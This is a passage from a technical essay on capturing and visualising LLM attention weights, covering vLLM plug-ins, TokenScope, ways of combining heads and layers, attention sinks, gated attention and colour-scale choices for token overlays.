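More flexible hooks don't solve this. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) present DMI-Lib, a library that can copy internal values from many more points in a model than ordinary hooks can reach. It adds between 0.4% and 6.8% to the running time in offline batch processing and about 6% on average in moderate online serving. But they still list attention weights as inaccessible under FlashAttention unless someone modifies the kernel.

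Hooks can copy the queries and keys, though, which are enough to calculate the weights afterwards. Yu and colleagues found that copying them in 16-bit precision slightly changed the model's output, because the copying step prevented the compiler from merging neighbouring operations. In 32-bit precision, the output was identical.

To get the weights for a token at position $p$, a tool applies the ordinary attention formula to each head's query from position $p-1$ and the keys from all positions up to $p-1$. The keys are normally in the key-value cache already, but the query isn't, so the tool has to save it during generation or run that position again. In Llama 3.1 8B, where each query has 128 entries, the queries of all 1,024 heads at one position take about 0.26 MB. Saving the queries for the 500-token answer therefore takes about 131 MB, compared with 8.4 GB for the finished rows of attention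 weights. The server also has to keep the cached keys, which take roughly half a gigabyte for 8,000 tokens, or rebuild them when the reader clicks.

The recomputation has to follow the model's attention rules. If the model uses rotary encoding, both the query and the keys must include the rotation. With grouped-query attention, each query head must use the keys its group shares. A head with a sliding window should have no weights outside the window, and if the model has a learned sink term, the softmax denominator must include it. Sparse attention is easy to get wrong because the cache may hold keys for tokens that the model did not select for attention. Including those keys would produce a full row of plausible weights that the model never computed.

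### What serving software provides

Companies that offer models to many users at once usually run them with serving software rather than `generate()`. One popular open-source program is vLLM, which relies on fast kernels. According to vLLM's documentation, its attention layer stores the keys and values, performs attention and returns the output. The documentation doesn't mention weights among the results.

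Since version 0.18.0, vLLM has been able to export hidden states, the vectors in the residual stream. According to Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, the feature is mainly for training small draft models, which propose tokens for a larger model to check. It saves hidden states only for prompt tokens, and for 8,000 tokens and four layers of Qwen3-8B they take up 268 MB. Saving a layer's queries and keys directly is simpler than recovering them from hidden states, which one could do in principle by submitting the prompt and the finished answer together as a new prompt, then applying the layer's own normalization, matrices and position encoding.

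Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) state in *vLLM Hook v1* that vLLM itself doesn't support access to attention. Their IBM plug-in for vLLM saves queries and keys while the model runs, and a separate component then recomputes the weights. The user lists the heads to capture in a configuration file. An example configuration for one of IBM's Granite models lists 41 heads and specifies only the last token's query. When the captured text is just the prompt, that is the right query for the first token of the answer.

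Ko and colleagues use the captured values mostly for automatic checks and rankings, not for pictures. In one example, the plug-in ranks a database's columns by relevance to a question, using one head's attention at the position where the answer is about to start. They report only a small slowdown during decoding but give no figure. They warn that capturing too many internal values can make the server much less usable.

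The method also works for many output tokens at once. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) describes hooks on every full-attention layer of a model in vLLM. In a single pass, the hooks save the queries and keys for a whole record of an AI agent's work. The attention row at each point where the agent started to reason can be computed from these saved values. For a larger model spread over two GPUs, each GPU saved the queries and keys for its own share of the attention heads, and the researchers combined the two parts afterwards.

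Other plug-ins extract less than a full row of attention weights. Glassbox, which vLLM (2026) introduces for monitoring models in production, collects queries and periodically reads keys back from the cache. It then computes summaries, such as how strongly a head concentrates on one dominant pattern. The sample settings extract some of these summaries every 32 tokens and others every 64. They might be enough to notice a model drifting off task, but they don't include the weights needed to highlight input tokens when a reader clicks "Blue".

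### TokenScope, a working example

*TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) describes an open-source research tool for programmers that implements most of the simple procedure and shows how a model writes code token by token. A generation server loads and runs an open-weight model. An orchestration server passes requests to it, tracks users' sessions and calculates statistics. The user reads the output and clicks on tokens on a web page.

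At each step, TokenScope records the probability of the chosen token, the main alternatives, the attention weights and several measures of uncertainty. The web page receives these while the model is still writing. Clicking a token shows its probability and alternatives, and a second panel lists the tokens it attended to and the later tokens that attended to it. The user can view each head's attention weights or the average across heads.

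A screenshot shows the "Attention Layer" field in the settings panel set to −1. Most such software is written in Python, where −1 usually refers to the last item in a list, so this setting probably selects the last layer. Showing one layer keeps the data small, but on a 32-layer model it leaves out 31 layers, and the attention that mattered might be in any of them. In the car example, a middle layer might have copied the colour to the last position, and the last layer might then have attended mostly to the start token.

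It isn't clear which row TokenScope shows. The system attaches the weights from each decoding step to the token that step produced, which suggests the row at the position before the token. But the paper's formulas refer to the attention weight "from token" $t_j$, which normally means the row at $t_j$ itself. A developer who reuses the code would need to check which one it uses.

TokenScope also looks in the other direction. It defines a token's attention mass as the average attention it receives from all the tokens generated after it:

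$$AM_h(t_i) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j=i+1}^{N} A_h(j, i)$$

$A_h(j,i)$ is the weight from token $j$ to token $i$ in head $h$, and $N$ is the number of tokens. The formula doesn't quite match the description, because it always divides by $N-1$ even though only $N-i$ tokens come after token $i$. Tokens near the end therefore get low scores even when later tokens attend to them strongly. If there are 100 tokens and each of the last ten gives 0.20 to token 90, the true average is 0.20, but the formula gives 0.02. Esmaeili also interprets attention mass as a measure of how much a token continues to influence later choices, which attention weights alone can't establish.

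Because code has a grammar, TokenScope can group tokens into expressions, statements, lines or larger blocks and show the attention between these groups. This is a more principled way to handle several tokens than averaging over whatever the user selects. Prose has no equally clear units, although sentences come close.

TokenScope also lets the user replace any generated token and have the model continue from there. In one demonstration, the user replaces "return" in a sorting function with "print", and the model writes a second version of the code. The experiment shows how later code depends on that token, for which the attention display gives only indirect evidence. It doesn't show what in the prompt led the model to write "return".

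Esmaeili acknowledges that TokenScope is slower than production software because it has to extract, aggregate and transfer the data it records, but gives no measurements. The examples use small models, with 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters.

### What an interface to a closed model can show

Every method so far requires access to the model while it runs. The company that operates a closed model has that access and could build an overlay, but outside developers receive only text and sometimes token probabilities. They also can't recompute a row of attention weights, because they don't have the queries or keys.

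They can still run ablations, for instance by sending the prompt again without Ben's sentence. If the service doesn't report probabilities, the interface has to request many answers and count how often "Blue" comes up. Each removal takes at least one extra request, so for a long document it makes sense to remove whole sentences or paragraphs at a time. The shading would then show influence instead of attention, which may be closer to what the reader wanted.

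A developer could also feed the same conversation to an open-weight model and display that model's attention. The weights would be real, but they would come from a different model, which may split the text into different tokens and reach the answer differently. The display needs a label naming the open-weight model.

The easiest option is for the interface to send the prompt and answer back to the closed model, have it score each word of the prompt by importance, and shade the words by score. For the car example, the model might give "blue" 0.9, "Ben" 0.7 and "red" 0.1, and the result could look just like an attention overlay.

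The model generates those scores as new text, in the same way as any other answer. It can't read them from the original run's attention weights, because those weights are not part of the new prompt, and with a fast kernel they never existed in memory. The model can still make a sensible guess, as could a person who had read the question and the answer. But it might well give "Ben" a high score even if it had simply repeated the last colour in the prompt. An ablation can test whether the guess is right.

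## Combining heads and layers into one score per token

When a reader clicks "Blue", the tool gets 1,024 attention rows from a model like Llama 3.1 8B, one per head. An overlay can give each prompt token only one shade, so the tool has to combine the token's 1,024 weights into a single score. There is no standard way to do this, and the choice of method can change which token is shaded darkest.

Two heads are enough to show the problem. The first, which I'll call the colour head, is the one from the earlier examples that gives "blue" a weight of 0.65. The second, the idle head, gives nearly all its weight to the start token:

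| Token | Colour head | Idle head | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| "red" | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.05 |
| "Ben" | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.15 |
| "blue" | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.335 | 0.65 |
| "?" | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

The start token gets the highest score whether the tool averages the two rows or takes the larger weight. The reader never typed that token, and it contains no information about the car.

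### Four common ways to combine the rows

Let $a_j^{(l,h)}$ be the weight on token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, always from the position just before the clicked token. If the model has $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, the simplest score is the average over all of them:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_j^{(l,h)}$$

mattneary computes this average for the whole text at once and keeps only the resulting matrix. To get the scores for a selected passage, one multiplies the matrix by a vector that marks the selection. Averaging is convenient because the scores sum to 1 whenever the rows do, and because it shrinks the data enormously. The 8.4 GB of rows behind a 500-token answer to an 8,000-token prompt becomes about 8 MB.

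Averaging weights every head equally, even though most heads probably have little to do with the colour of Ben's car. If one head out of 1,024 gives "blue" 0.65 and the others give it 0.02 each, the average is 0.021, so the one head that retrieved the colour has almost no effect on the shade.

Averaging over layers also merges different steps of the computation. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) gives an example from a model that translates German into English. When the latest English word was "a" and the next was "student", attention focused on "ein" ("a") in the earlier layers and on "Schüler" ("student") in the later ones. An averaged overlay would shade both German words, and a reader who clicked "student" could easily think "ein" was part of the reason the model chose it.

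Some tools use only the last layer, as TokenScope seems to do in its screenshot:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_j^{(L,h)}$$

The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B supplies 32 of the 1,024 rows. It is a natural choice because it is closest to the output, but the model may already have retrieved the colour in an earlier layer. If the colour head were in layer 20 and the idle head were the only head in the last layer, the overlay would show 0.90 on the start token and 0.02 on "blue".

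A tool can also keep the layers separate. *Attention-Viewer* (wln20, 2024) averages the heads within each layer and draws one heat map per layer, with an option to draw each head on its own. This would help somebody studying the model, but 32 heat maps are too many for a person who just wants to know where "Blue" came from.

The maximum rescues a lone head:

$$s_j = \max_{l,h}\; a_j^{(l,h)}$$

"Blue" keeps its 0.65 no matter how many other heads give it little attention, but any other head can make a token dark in the same way. Some heads attend to the previous token almost regardless of what it is, and in the five-token prompt the token before "?" is "blue". Such a head could turn "blue" dark even if it has nothing to do with colours.

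False alarms also become more likely as models grow. If each of 1,024 heads independently had a 1% chance of giving "red" more than 0.5 for some unrelated reason, at least one would almost certainly do so. Real heads aren't independent, but having more of them still creates more chances for a false alarm. Maximum scores also don't sum to 1 (in the table they add up to 1.80).

Finally, the tool can let the user choose a head, $h^*$ in layer $l^*$, and show its row unchanged:

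$$s_j = a_j^{(l^*,h^*)}$$

Ferdi and Samu's *A Deep Gaze into Attention Heads* offers a small web demo of this kind, which accepts texts of up to about 50 characters. Such a display shows weights that the model actually computed, but it leaves out the other heads. It also makes it easy to choose a head because its picture looks plausible. Somebody who browses 1,024 heads will probably find one that makes "blue" dark and stop there.

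It is safer to choose the head before seeing its row, based on how it behaves in other texts. The website Neuronpedia hosts a version of HeadVis, the tool by Luger and colleagues, that supports this. For Qwen3.5-9B, it can rank heads by measures such as how strongly they attend to the previous token or how widely they spread their attention, and list the top eight.

A more elaborate tool could learn a weight for each head from ablations, or multiply the attention weights of successive layers together, a method called attention rollout.

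### Attention sinks

The idle head is invented but realistic. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes the attention sink as language models' tendency to give the first token significant attention even when its meaning is unimportant. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) credits the name to Xiao and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2023. Xiao and colleagues found that models with sliding-window attention must keep such tokens in view to retain their performance. Others had noticed the pattern in 2019 and called it "null attention" or a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.

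Barbero and colleagues measured how common sinks are in three Llama 3.1 models, using 170 prompts. They counted the heads whose mean weight on the first token was above 0.8:

| Model | Heads | Heads above 0.8 | Minimum for the average over all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1,024 | 46% | 0.37 |
| 70B | 5,120 | 73% | 0.59 |
| 405B | 16,128 | 78% | 0.63 |

The last column is a lower bound. If 78% of heads give the first token more than 0.8, the average over all heads must be above 0.63, even if the other 22% give it nothing. An overlay that averages all the heads of the 405B model would therefore usually leave less than 40% of the score for the rest of the conversation.

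Barbero and colleagues also state that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the 405B model's attention goes to the start token. This is a share of attention weight, whereas the 78% in the table is a share of heads, so either number could be much higher or lower without the other changing by the same amount.

Sinks are possible partly because a standard attention row always sums to 1, so a head must distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant. If it puts 0.90 on a token with a very short value vector, the weighted vector is also very short, and the residual stream barely changes.

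Barbero and colleagues show this in a first-layer head of Gemma 7B, an open-weight Google model. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and attends to the start token otherwise. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector of all the tokens and the start token has the shortest, so the head makes a large change when the previous token is an apostrophe and hardly any change when it isn't. An overlay that shows only weights would make the head look equally active in both cases.

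This explains how a head can do nothing, but not why so many heads in a large model should do nothing so often. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends vectors from different positions, and after enough blending the vectors could become so similar that the model could no longer tell the tokens apart. They derive a limit on how much a small change to the vector at position $i$, before the first layer, can alter the vector at position $j$ after the last:

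$$\left\| \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{a}^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar{a}^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar{a}^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

Each path goes from position $i$ to position $j$ through one position $k$ per layer. The $\bar{a}$ terms are attention weights summed over the heads of a layer, plus a small term when a path stays at the same position. $C$ limits how much any layer can magnify a change. If most heads put their weight on the start token, the products along most other paths are small, and a change to one word doesn't spread far. More layers, more heads and longer texts add paths, so the theory predicts stronger attention sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

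The Llama figures fit the prediction about size, although the three models also differ in many other ways. A controlled experiment supports the prediction about length. Barbero and colleagues trained small models (about 120 million parameters) on the same amount of text but with different maximum lengths. Models that saw only 128 tokens at a time developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer stretches developed strong ones. All the models predicted new text about equally well.

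A third experiment is harder to interpret. Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, and the change spread much further through the model when they removed the start token. But removing the token may simply have broken the model. In one of their own small models, which was always given a start token in training, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

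### The first word can be a sink too

Sinks don't depend on a special start token. When Barbero and colleagues trained a model without a fixed start token, about 65% of its heads still gave the first token a mean weight above 0.3, whatever that token was. If a chat format put the user's text first, the sink in the full example could fall on "Ann". A reader would then see "Ann" shaded dark for an answer about Ben's car and might conclude that the model had confused the two owners.

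In GPT-2, how much attention later tokens give the first token depends on its position and hardly at all on which token it is. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, ran the smallest version of the model on 300 texts, each cut to 40 tokens. Tokens in the second half of each text gave the first position an average attention weight of 0.563. Erasing the first token's identity left this almost unchanged, at 0.561. Replacing the first position's position vector with the second's instead reduced the weight to 0.017.

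They traced the sink to a fixed vector that GPT-2 adds to every query. This vector matches the key at the first position unusually well, which raises that position's score by the same amount for every query. Part of the dark shade on the start token would therefore be the same for "Blue" as for any other token the reader could click.

Ran-Milo and colleagues averaged over layers 4 to 11 of GPT-2's 12, because sinks are weaker in the first three layers and the last. If the same holds for a chat model, a last-layer overlay will look cleaner and be easier to read than one that averages all layers, but that isn't evidence that the last layer mattered most in producing the token.

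The paper also notes that other models have sinks despite lacking parts of the GPT-2 mechanism. Different models probably produce sinks in different ways, so a correction that works well on one may fail on another.

### Dropping the start token

The obvious remedy is to leave out the start token. wln20's program has an option for this, because the first token usually gets so much attention that differences between the other tokens are hard to see. In the two-head example, the remaining average scores add up to 0.50, so dividing each by 0.50 makes them sum to 1 again. "Blue" then gets 0.67 and "Ben" gets 0.17, which looks more sensible.

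The order of the steps matters, though. If the tool rescales each head's row first and averages afterwards, it gets a different result:

| Token | Average, then rescale | Rescale, then average |
|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| "Ben" | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| "blue" | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| "?" | 0.09 | 0.23 |

In the right column, the idle head counts as much as the colour head, because rescaling turned its attention weights of 0.02 and 0.04 into 0.20 and 0.40. In the left column, each head counts in proportion to the attention it gave to tokens other than the start token, so the colour head counts nine times as much as the idle head. Averaging before rescaling is clearly better here, and it should matter even more in a model where most heads are idle.

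Even then, rescaling can make a small amount of attention look like a moderately interesting pattern in the overlay. If both heads were idle, dropping the start token would give "?" a score of 0.40 and the other three tokens 0.20 each, although the heads had given 90% of their weight to the start token. A tool that drops the start token should at least display how much attention it removed.

Dropping one token also fails when there is a second sink. wln20 compared two compressed versions of Llama 2 on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In the more heavily compressed version, the first full stop no longer attracted attention from other tokens, and the tokens after it attended strongly to the start token instead. The full stop was apparently a second sink in the milder version, so it would have stayed strongly highlighted after the start token was dropped.

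Punctuation and special tokens sometimes carry useful information. A full stop might hold a summary of the sentence before it, and the marker that opens the assistant's turn signals the start of the answer. A fixed list of tokens to ignore would drop these tokens even when they are useful.

### Weighting by the length of what a head copies

Kobayashi and colleagues propose a correction that uses more of what the head computes. A head's contribution to the residual stream is a sum of vectors, one for each token it reads:

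$$o_i W^O = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = v_j W^O$$

Here $W^O$ is the head's own slice of the output projection, and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after that projection. (The full formula also includes bias terms, which many current models omit.) Instead of the weight alone, Kobayashi and colleagues measure the length of each vector in the sum:

$$\| a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \| = a_{ij}\, \| f(x_j) \|$$

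Suppose the projected vectors have length 0.1 at the start token and length 1 at every other token, in both heads. These lengths replace the value vectors in the earlier example. The start token's average score falls from 0.50 to 0.05, while the others stay the same. The scores now add up to 0.55, so the start token's share falls from 50% to about 9%, and the share of "blue" rises from 34% to 61%. The calculation doesn't require identifying the sink token first, so it would also correct for a full stop acting as a sink.

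Kobayashi and colleagues tested the idea on 992 Wikipedia passages using BERT, which reads a whole text at once and doesn't write answers. BERT seemed to give a lot of attention to punctuation and to its separator token, which marks the end of a passage, when measured by weight alone, but these tokens contributed little when measured by length. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that gave it the most weight tended to have the shortest vectors to copy. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

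The correction is much smaller for ordinary tokens than for sinks. Within an average BERT head, vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean, which would hardly change the shade on "Ben" or "blue". Rarer words had longer vectors (the rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75), but frequency rank had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). Weighting by length should therefore make common words like "a" and "is" a little paler.

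In a German-to-English translation model, vector lengths also gave more accurate word alignments (which German word matches which English one) than weights alone. This is a useful check because people had marked the correct alignments in advance. Finding what made a chat model write "Blue" is a different task, and it has no marked answers to check against.

To cover a whole model, a tool can add up the products over all heads and layers:

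$$s_j = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_j^{(l,h)}\, \bigl\| f^{(l,h)}(x_j) \bigr\|$$

The calculation is cheaper than it looks. In Llama 3.1 8B, each projected vector has 4,096 entries, so storing one for every head and every token of an 8,000-token prompt would take about 67 GB. But the score needs only the lengths, and the tool can compute those from the value vectors in the cache, since

$$\| v_j W^O \|^2 = v_j \,(W^O W^{O\top})\, v_j^\top$$

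The matrix in brackets is only 128 by 128 for each head, and the tool can compute it once for the model. The lengths don't depend on which token the reader clicks, so the tool needs to compute them only once per prompt token. Heads that share a value vector through grouped-query attention still have their own slices of $W^O$, so each head needs its own length.

When scores are summed over layers, a layer that writes longer vectors contributes more to the total. But the residual stream tends to grow as layers add to it, so a vector of a given length tends to change it less in later layers. A tool could divide each layer's scores by the length of the residual stream at that layer. It could also rescale every layer to the same total, but then layers that add almost nothing would count as much as the rest. I don't think there is an obviously correct choice.

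### What vector length misses

Summing the lengths of the vectors that heads copy from a token can overstate its contribution, because the vectors can cancel. If one head adds (0, 2) to the residual stream from "blue" and another head in the same layer adds (0, −2), the net contribution is zero, but the lengths add up to 4 and "blue" gets a dark highlight. Contributions from two tokens can also cancel if a head copies opposite vectors from them. Summing attention weights has the same problem, because they are never negative.

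Kobayashi and colleagues note that their analysis also works for all the heads of a layer together. The tool would then add the vectors for each token before measuring the length:

$$s_j^{(l)} = \Bigl\| \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_j^{(l,h)}\, f^{(l,h)}(x_j) \Bigr\|$$

This correctly gives the "blue" in the example a score of 0. It doesn't account for cancellation between two tokens or between layers. A later layer can remove what an earlier one added, and both steps would still add to the token's score.

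Length also ignores direction. A vector that makes "Blue" more likely can be as long as one that makes "Red" more likely, or one that encodes only that the sentence is a question. One could measure only the part of each vector that directly raises the probability of "Blue", but then a head that affects the answer only through a later layer might score zero. A long vector is evidence that the head copied a lot from a position, which the weight alone can't show, but the answer may have depended on a much shorter vector.

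### Models with gates or sink terms

Some newer models give heads another way to do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 variants of a gate, a learned filter that can shrink what a head copies. The variant that worked best acts after the head has mixed the value vectors:

$$o_i' = o_i \odot \sigma(x_i W_\theta)$$

$W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is a function that turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate depends on the vector $x_i$ at the query position. When the gate's entries are close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of its attention row.

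With the gate, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In layer 21, which had a particularly strong sink, it fell from 83% to 4%. The models also scored slightly better on several benchmarks, and the gate slowed them by less than 2%. The result fits the idea that a sink lets a head switch off, since the sink mostly disappeared once heads had a gate.

The start token should then no longer dominate an averaged overlay, but a new problem takes its place. The row of a gated head still sums to 1, and the gate can be nearly closed. Suppose the idle head no longer needs the start token and spreads its weight as in the third column below, with a gate of 0.02, while the colour head has a gate of 0.90:

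| Token | Colour head | Idle head | Plain average | Share after gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| "red" | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| "Ben" | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| "blue" | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.64 |
| "?" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.06 |

The plain average makes "red" darker than "Ben", although the head responsible added almost nothing to the residual stream. This mistake may be worse than a dark start token, which people who know about attention sinks can learn to ignore, because a dark patch on "red" looks like real information about the answer. Multiplying each row by the head's gate before averaging largely removes the patch (last column).

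This works when a head has one gate value. The best-performing variant of Qiu and colleagues has a separate gate value for each entry of the head's output, so no single number can correct the row. The tool would have to apply the gate to each value vector, project the result and measure its length, which combines gating with the method of Kobayashi and colleagues. A tool that recomputes attention from saved queries and keys would also have to save the gate.

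A learned sink term, the extra number in the softmax denominator of models like MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4, is easier to handle. If the idle head put its 0.90 into the sink term instead of the start token, its visible row would be 0, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04. The average of the two heads would then be 0.05 for the start token and unchanged for the other tokens. These averages happen to match the result of weighting by length. As long as the tool doesn't rescale the visible weights, the idle head contributes little to the average because its weights sum to only 0.10.

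## Turning scores into colours, and how readers judge them

Once a tool has one score per token, it chooses the range of scores that the colours will cover, rescales each score to a shade between 0% and 100%, converts the shade to a colour, and draws that colour behind the token. These steps can make the same scores look sharply focused or evenly spread.

If lo and hi are the ends of the chosen range, the shade for token $j$ is

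$$t_j = \frac{s_j - \text{lo}}{\text{hi} - \text{lo}}$$

and the tool cuts off anything below 0% or above 100%. The simplest way to draw the result is to lay one colour over the page and use the shade as its opacity:

$$\text{displayed colour} = t_j \times \text{overlay colour} + (1 - t_j) \times \text{page colour}$$

Suppose the overlay colour is a purple with red, green and blue values of (80, 0, 160) out of 255. At 65% opacity, it gives (141, 89, 193), a medium purple, on a white page and (52, 0, 104) on a black page. Higher scores make a patch darker on the white page but brighter on the black one, so the legend "darker means more attention" is wrong in dark mode. Black letters also get hard to read on the strongest shades. The tool can limit the opacity or switch those letters to white.

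### Four ways to scale the same row

Linear scaling uses a fixed range, normally 0 to 1, so a score of 0.335 becomes a shade of 33.5%. Min-max scaling uses the lowest and highest scores in the row as the ends of the range. Logarithmic scaling does the same with the logarithms of the scores, so doubling a score always adds the same amount of shade. A score of 0 has no logarithm, so the tool needs a small minimum value. Rank scaling uses only the order of the scores and spaces the shades evenly from the lowest score to the highest.

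Here is what each method does to the average of the colour head and the idle head:

| Token | Score | Linear | Min-max | Logarithmic | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.500 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "red" | 0.035 | 3.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Ben" | 0.085 | 8.5% | 11% | 33% | 50% |
| "blue" | 0.335 | 33.5% | 65% | 85% | 75% |
| "?" | 0.045 | 4.5% | 2% | 9% | 25% |

If the tool drops the start token before scaling, and leaves the other scores as they are, the shades become:

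| Token | Score | Linear | Min-max | Logarithmic | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.035 | 3.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Ben" | 0.085 | 8.5% | 17% | 39% | 67% |
| "blue" | 0.335 | 33.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "?" | 0.045 | 4.5% | 3% | 11% | 33% |

"Ben" always has a score of 0.085, but its shade ranges from 8.5% to 67% depending on the scaling. A reader might not notice it with linear scaling, while rank scaling makes it look like a major part of the answer.

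Linear scaling is the only one of the four in which a token's shade doesn't depend on the other scores in the row, but it is nearly useless for long prompts, where most scores are tiny and the whole page stays white. Logarithmic scaling makes weak tokens visible, which helps when scores differ by factors of a thousand, but it exaggerates them. "Ben" has a quarter of the score of "blue" but gets 39% of its shade. Rank scaling gives "?" a third of the full shade because its score is 0.010 higher than that of "red".

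Min-max scaling exaggerates small differences when the scores in a row are nearly equal. Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.240, 0.245, 0.255 and 0.260. Min-max scaling turns these into 0%, 25%, 75% and 100%, so one token is white and another has the full colour, although their scores differ by only 0.020. A reader would see a clear pattern where there is almost none. Logarithmic scaling gives nearly the same shades (0%, 26%, 76% and 100%), and rank scaling spaces them evenly, as it always does.

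One can avoid this by fixing the bottom of the range at 0 and using the row's highest score as the top. The flat row then becomes 92%, 94%, 98% and 100%, so its shades look nearly equal, as its scores are. Without the start token, the averaged row becomes 10% for "red", 25% for "Ben", 100% for "blue" and 13% for "?". Shading is proportional to score, and the strongest token is always visible. This is probably the best default for a single click, although it makes every token in a flat row look important.

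### One range per click or one for the conversation

If the tool chooses a new range for every click, at least one token always gets the full colour. Suppose the highest visible score is 0.335 when the reader clicks "Blue" and 0.04 when the reader clicks the full stop after it. The darkest patch looks the same after both clicks. If the tool used one range for the whole conversation, with 0.335 at the top, the darkest patch for the full stop would get only 12% of the full colour.

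Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, used a common range of this kind for a different sort of word-importance score. They divided every score by 0.405, the largest in their data, to fill the colour range. This works well for a fixed set of sentences, but in a chat, one unusually high score would make everything else pale, and a new maximum in a later answer would change the colours of earlier answers. Attention scores also tend to shrink as the conversation grows.

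Setting the colour range separately for each click therefore suits readers who want to know which tokens stood out for "Blue", as long as the display also shows the highest score as a number. Using the same range for every click is better for comparing clicks, but only if the prompts are of similar length.

### Word pieces, hidden tokens and thresholds

Readers think in words, so many tools combine the scores of a split word's pieces before colouring it. The method affects which words look most important. For example, if the tokenizer splits "Ben's" into "Ben" (0.03) and "'s" (0.09), and "blue" scores 0.10, summing gives "Ben's" 0.12 and makes it darker than "blue", while averaging gives it 0.06 and makes it paler.

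Summing the attention weights of a word's tokens gives the total share of attention that went to the word, and keeps the scores adding up to 1. But it favours words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces, such as rare names. Averaging removes that advantage but can hide a high-scoring piece, since scores of 0.02 and 0.30 average only 0.16.

The difference is greater for whole sentences. A sentence of 20 tokens with scores of 0.01 each adds up to 0.20, more than a single token with 0.15. In *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) describe a Google tool that sums scores over words, sentences or paragraphs and adjusts the colour range to match. They acknowledge that long segments look more important than their scores imply, although their informal tests suggested this wasn't a major problem. Users can switch back to separate tokens.

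Hidden prompt tokens can affect the colours of the visible text. The two tables differ only in whether the start token helped set the range, and a long system message can have the same effect. If a tool includes hidden tokens in the range, the visible text may look pale for no apparent reason. The tool could add a small label at the top of the chat, such as "hidden instructions", and shade it on the same scale to show that some of the attention went there.

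Thresholds remove clutter by leaving low scores uncoloured. A threshold of 0.05 on the averaged row would leave only "Ben" and "blue" among the visible tokens. But a token with a score of 0.049 would look irrelevant, while one with 0.051 would be tinted. In a long prompt, 1,000 tokens with scores of 0.0005 each would vanish even though together they received half the attention. A safer design lets the reader move the threshold and displays the total score it hides.

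### Choosing the colours

A single hue that gets steadily darker is a good choice for an overlay on a white page. *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), a paper on judging colour scales, credits Ware and colleagues with the principle that lightness should change in one direction as the value rises. Otherwise people see boundaries that aren't in the data. *PromptExp* (2024) describes an interface that uses darker colours for the more important parts of a prompt, as most readers would expect.

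Rainbow scales break this rule because their lightness goes up and down as the hue changes. *Measuring the Effects of Scalar and Spherical Colormaps on Ensembles* (2018) lists their known faults as uneven steps, a lack of order and artificial boundaries. In an overlay, a token scoring 0.49 might be green and one scoring 0.51 yellow, which would make them look like different kinds of token. It also isn't obvious whether green means more attention than purple.

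Studies disagree about colourful scales. *Science in a Blink* (2024) cites recent studies in which they helped people interpret continuous data. *A Review and Collation of Graphical Perception Knowledge for Visualization Recommendation* (2021) contrasts two sets of experiments. Liu and Heer found the rainbow scale worst for putting colours in order and would abandon it. Reda and colleagues still recommend it, or another scale with several hues, for reading values from data with fine spatial detail. Readers of an overlay mostly want to know which of two tokens scored higher, so the result on ordering seems more relevant, although none of this work tested shaded words.

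Even well-designed colour scales can mislead readers when used behind text. *Evaluating judgment of spatial correlation in visual displays of scalar field distributions* (2025) describes two popular scales, Blues and Viridis. Blues runs from light blue to navy, and Viridis runs from dark purple through green to bright yellow. Both change evenly in lightness, but on a white page Viridis would give the tokens with the lowest scores the darkest patches unless the designer reversed it.

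Colour blindness is another reason to avoid rainbow colour scales. *A Testing Environment for Continuous Colormaps* (2020) cites a demonstration by Light and Bartlein, who used temperature data for North and South America to show that a rainbow scale is highly confusing for people with impaired colour vision. A single hue that varies in lightness mostly avoids the problem because it still works in greyscale. Red-to-green scales are unsuitable because colour-blind readers may confuse the two colours. They would also suggest that some tokens counted against the answer, although attention weights are never negative.

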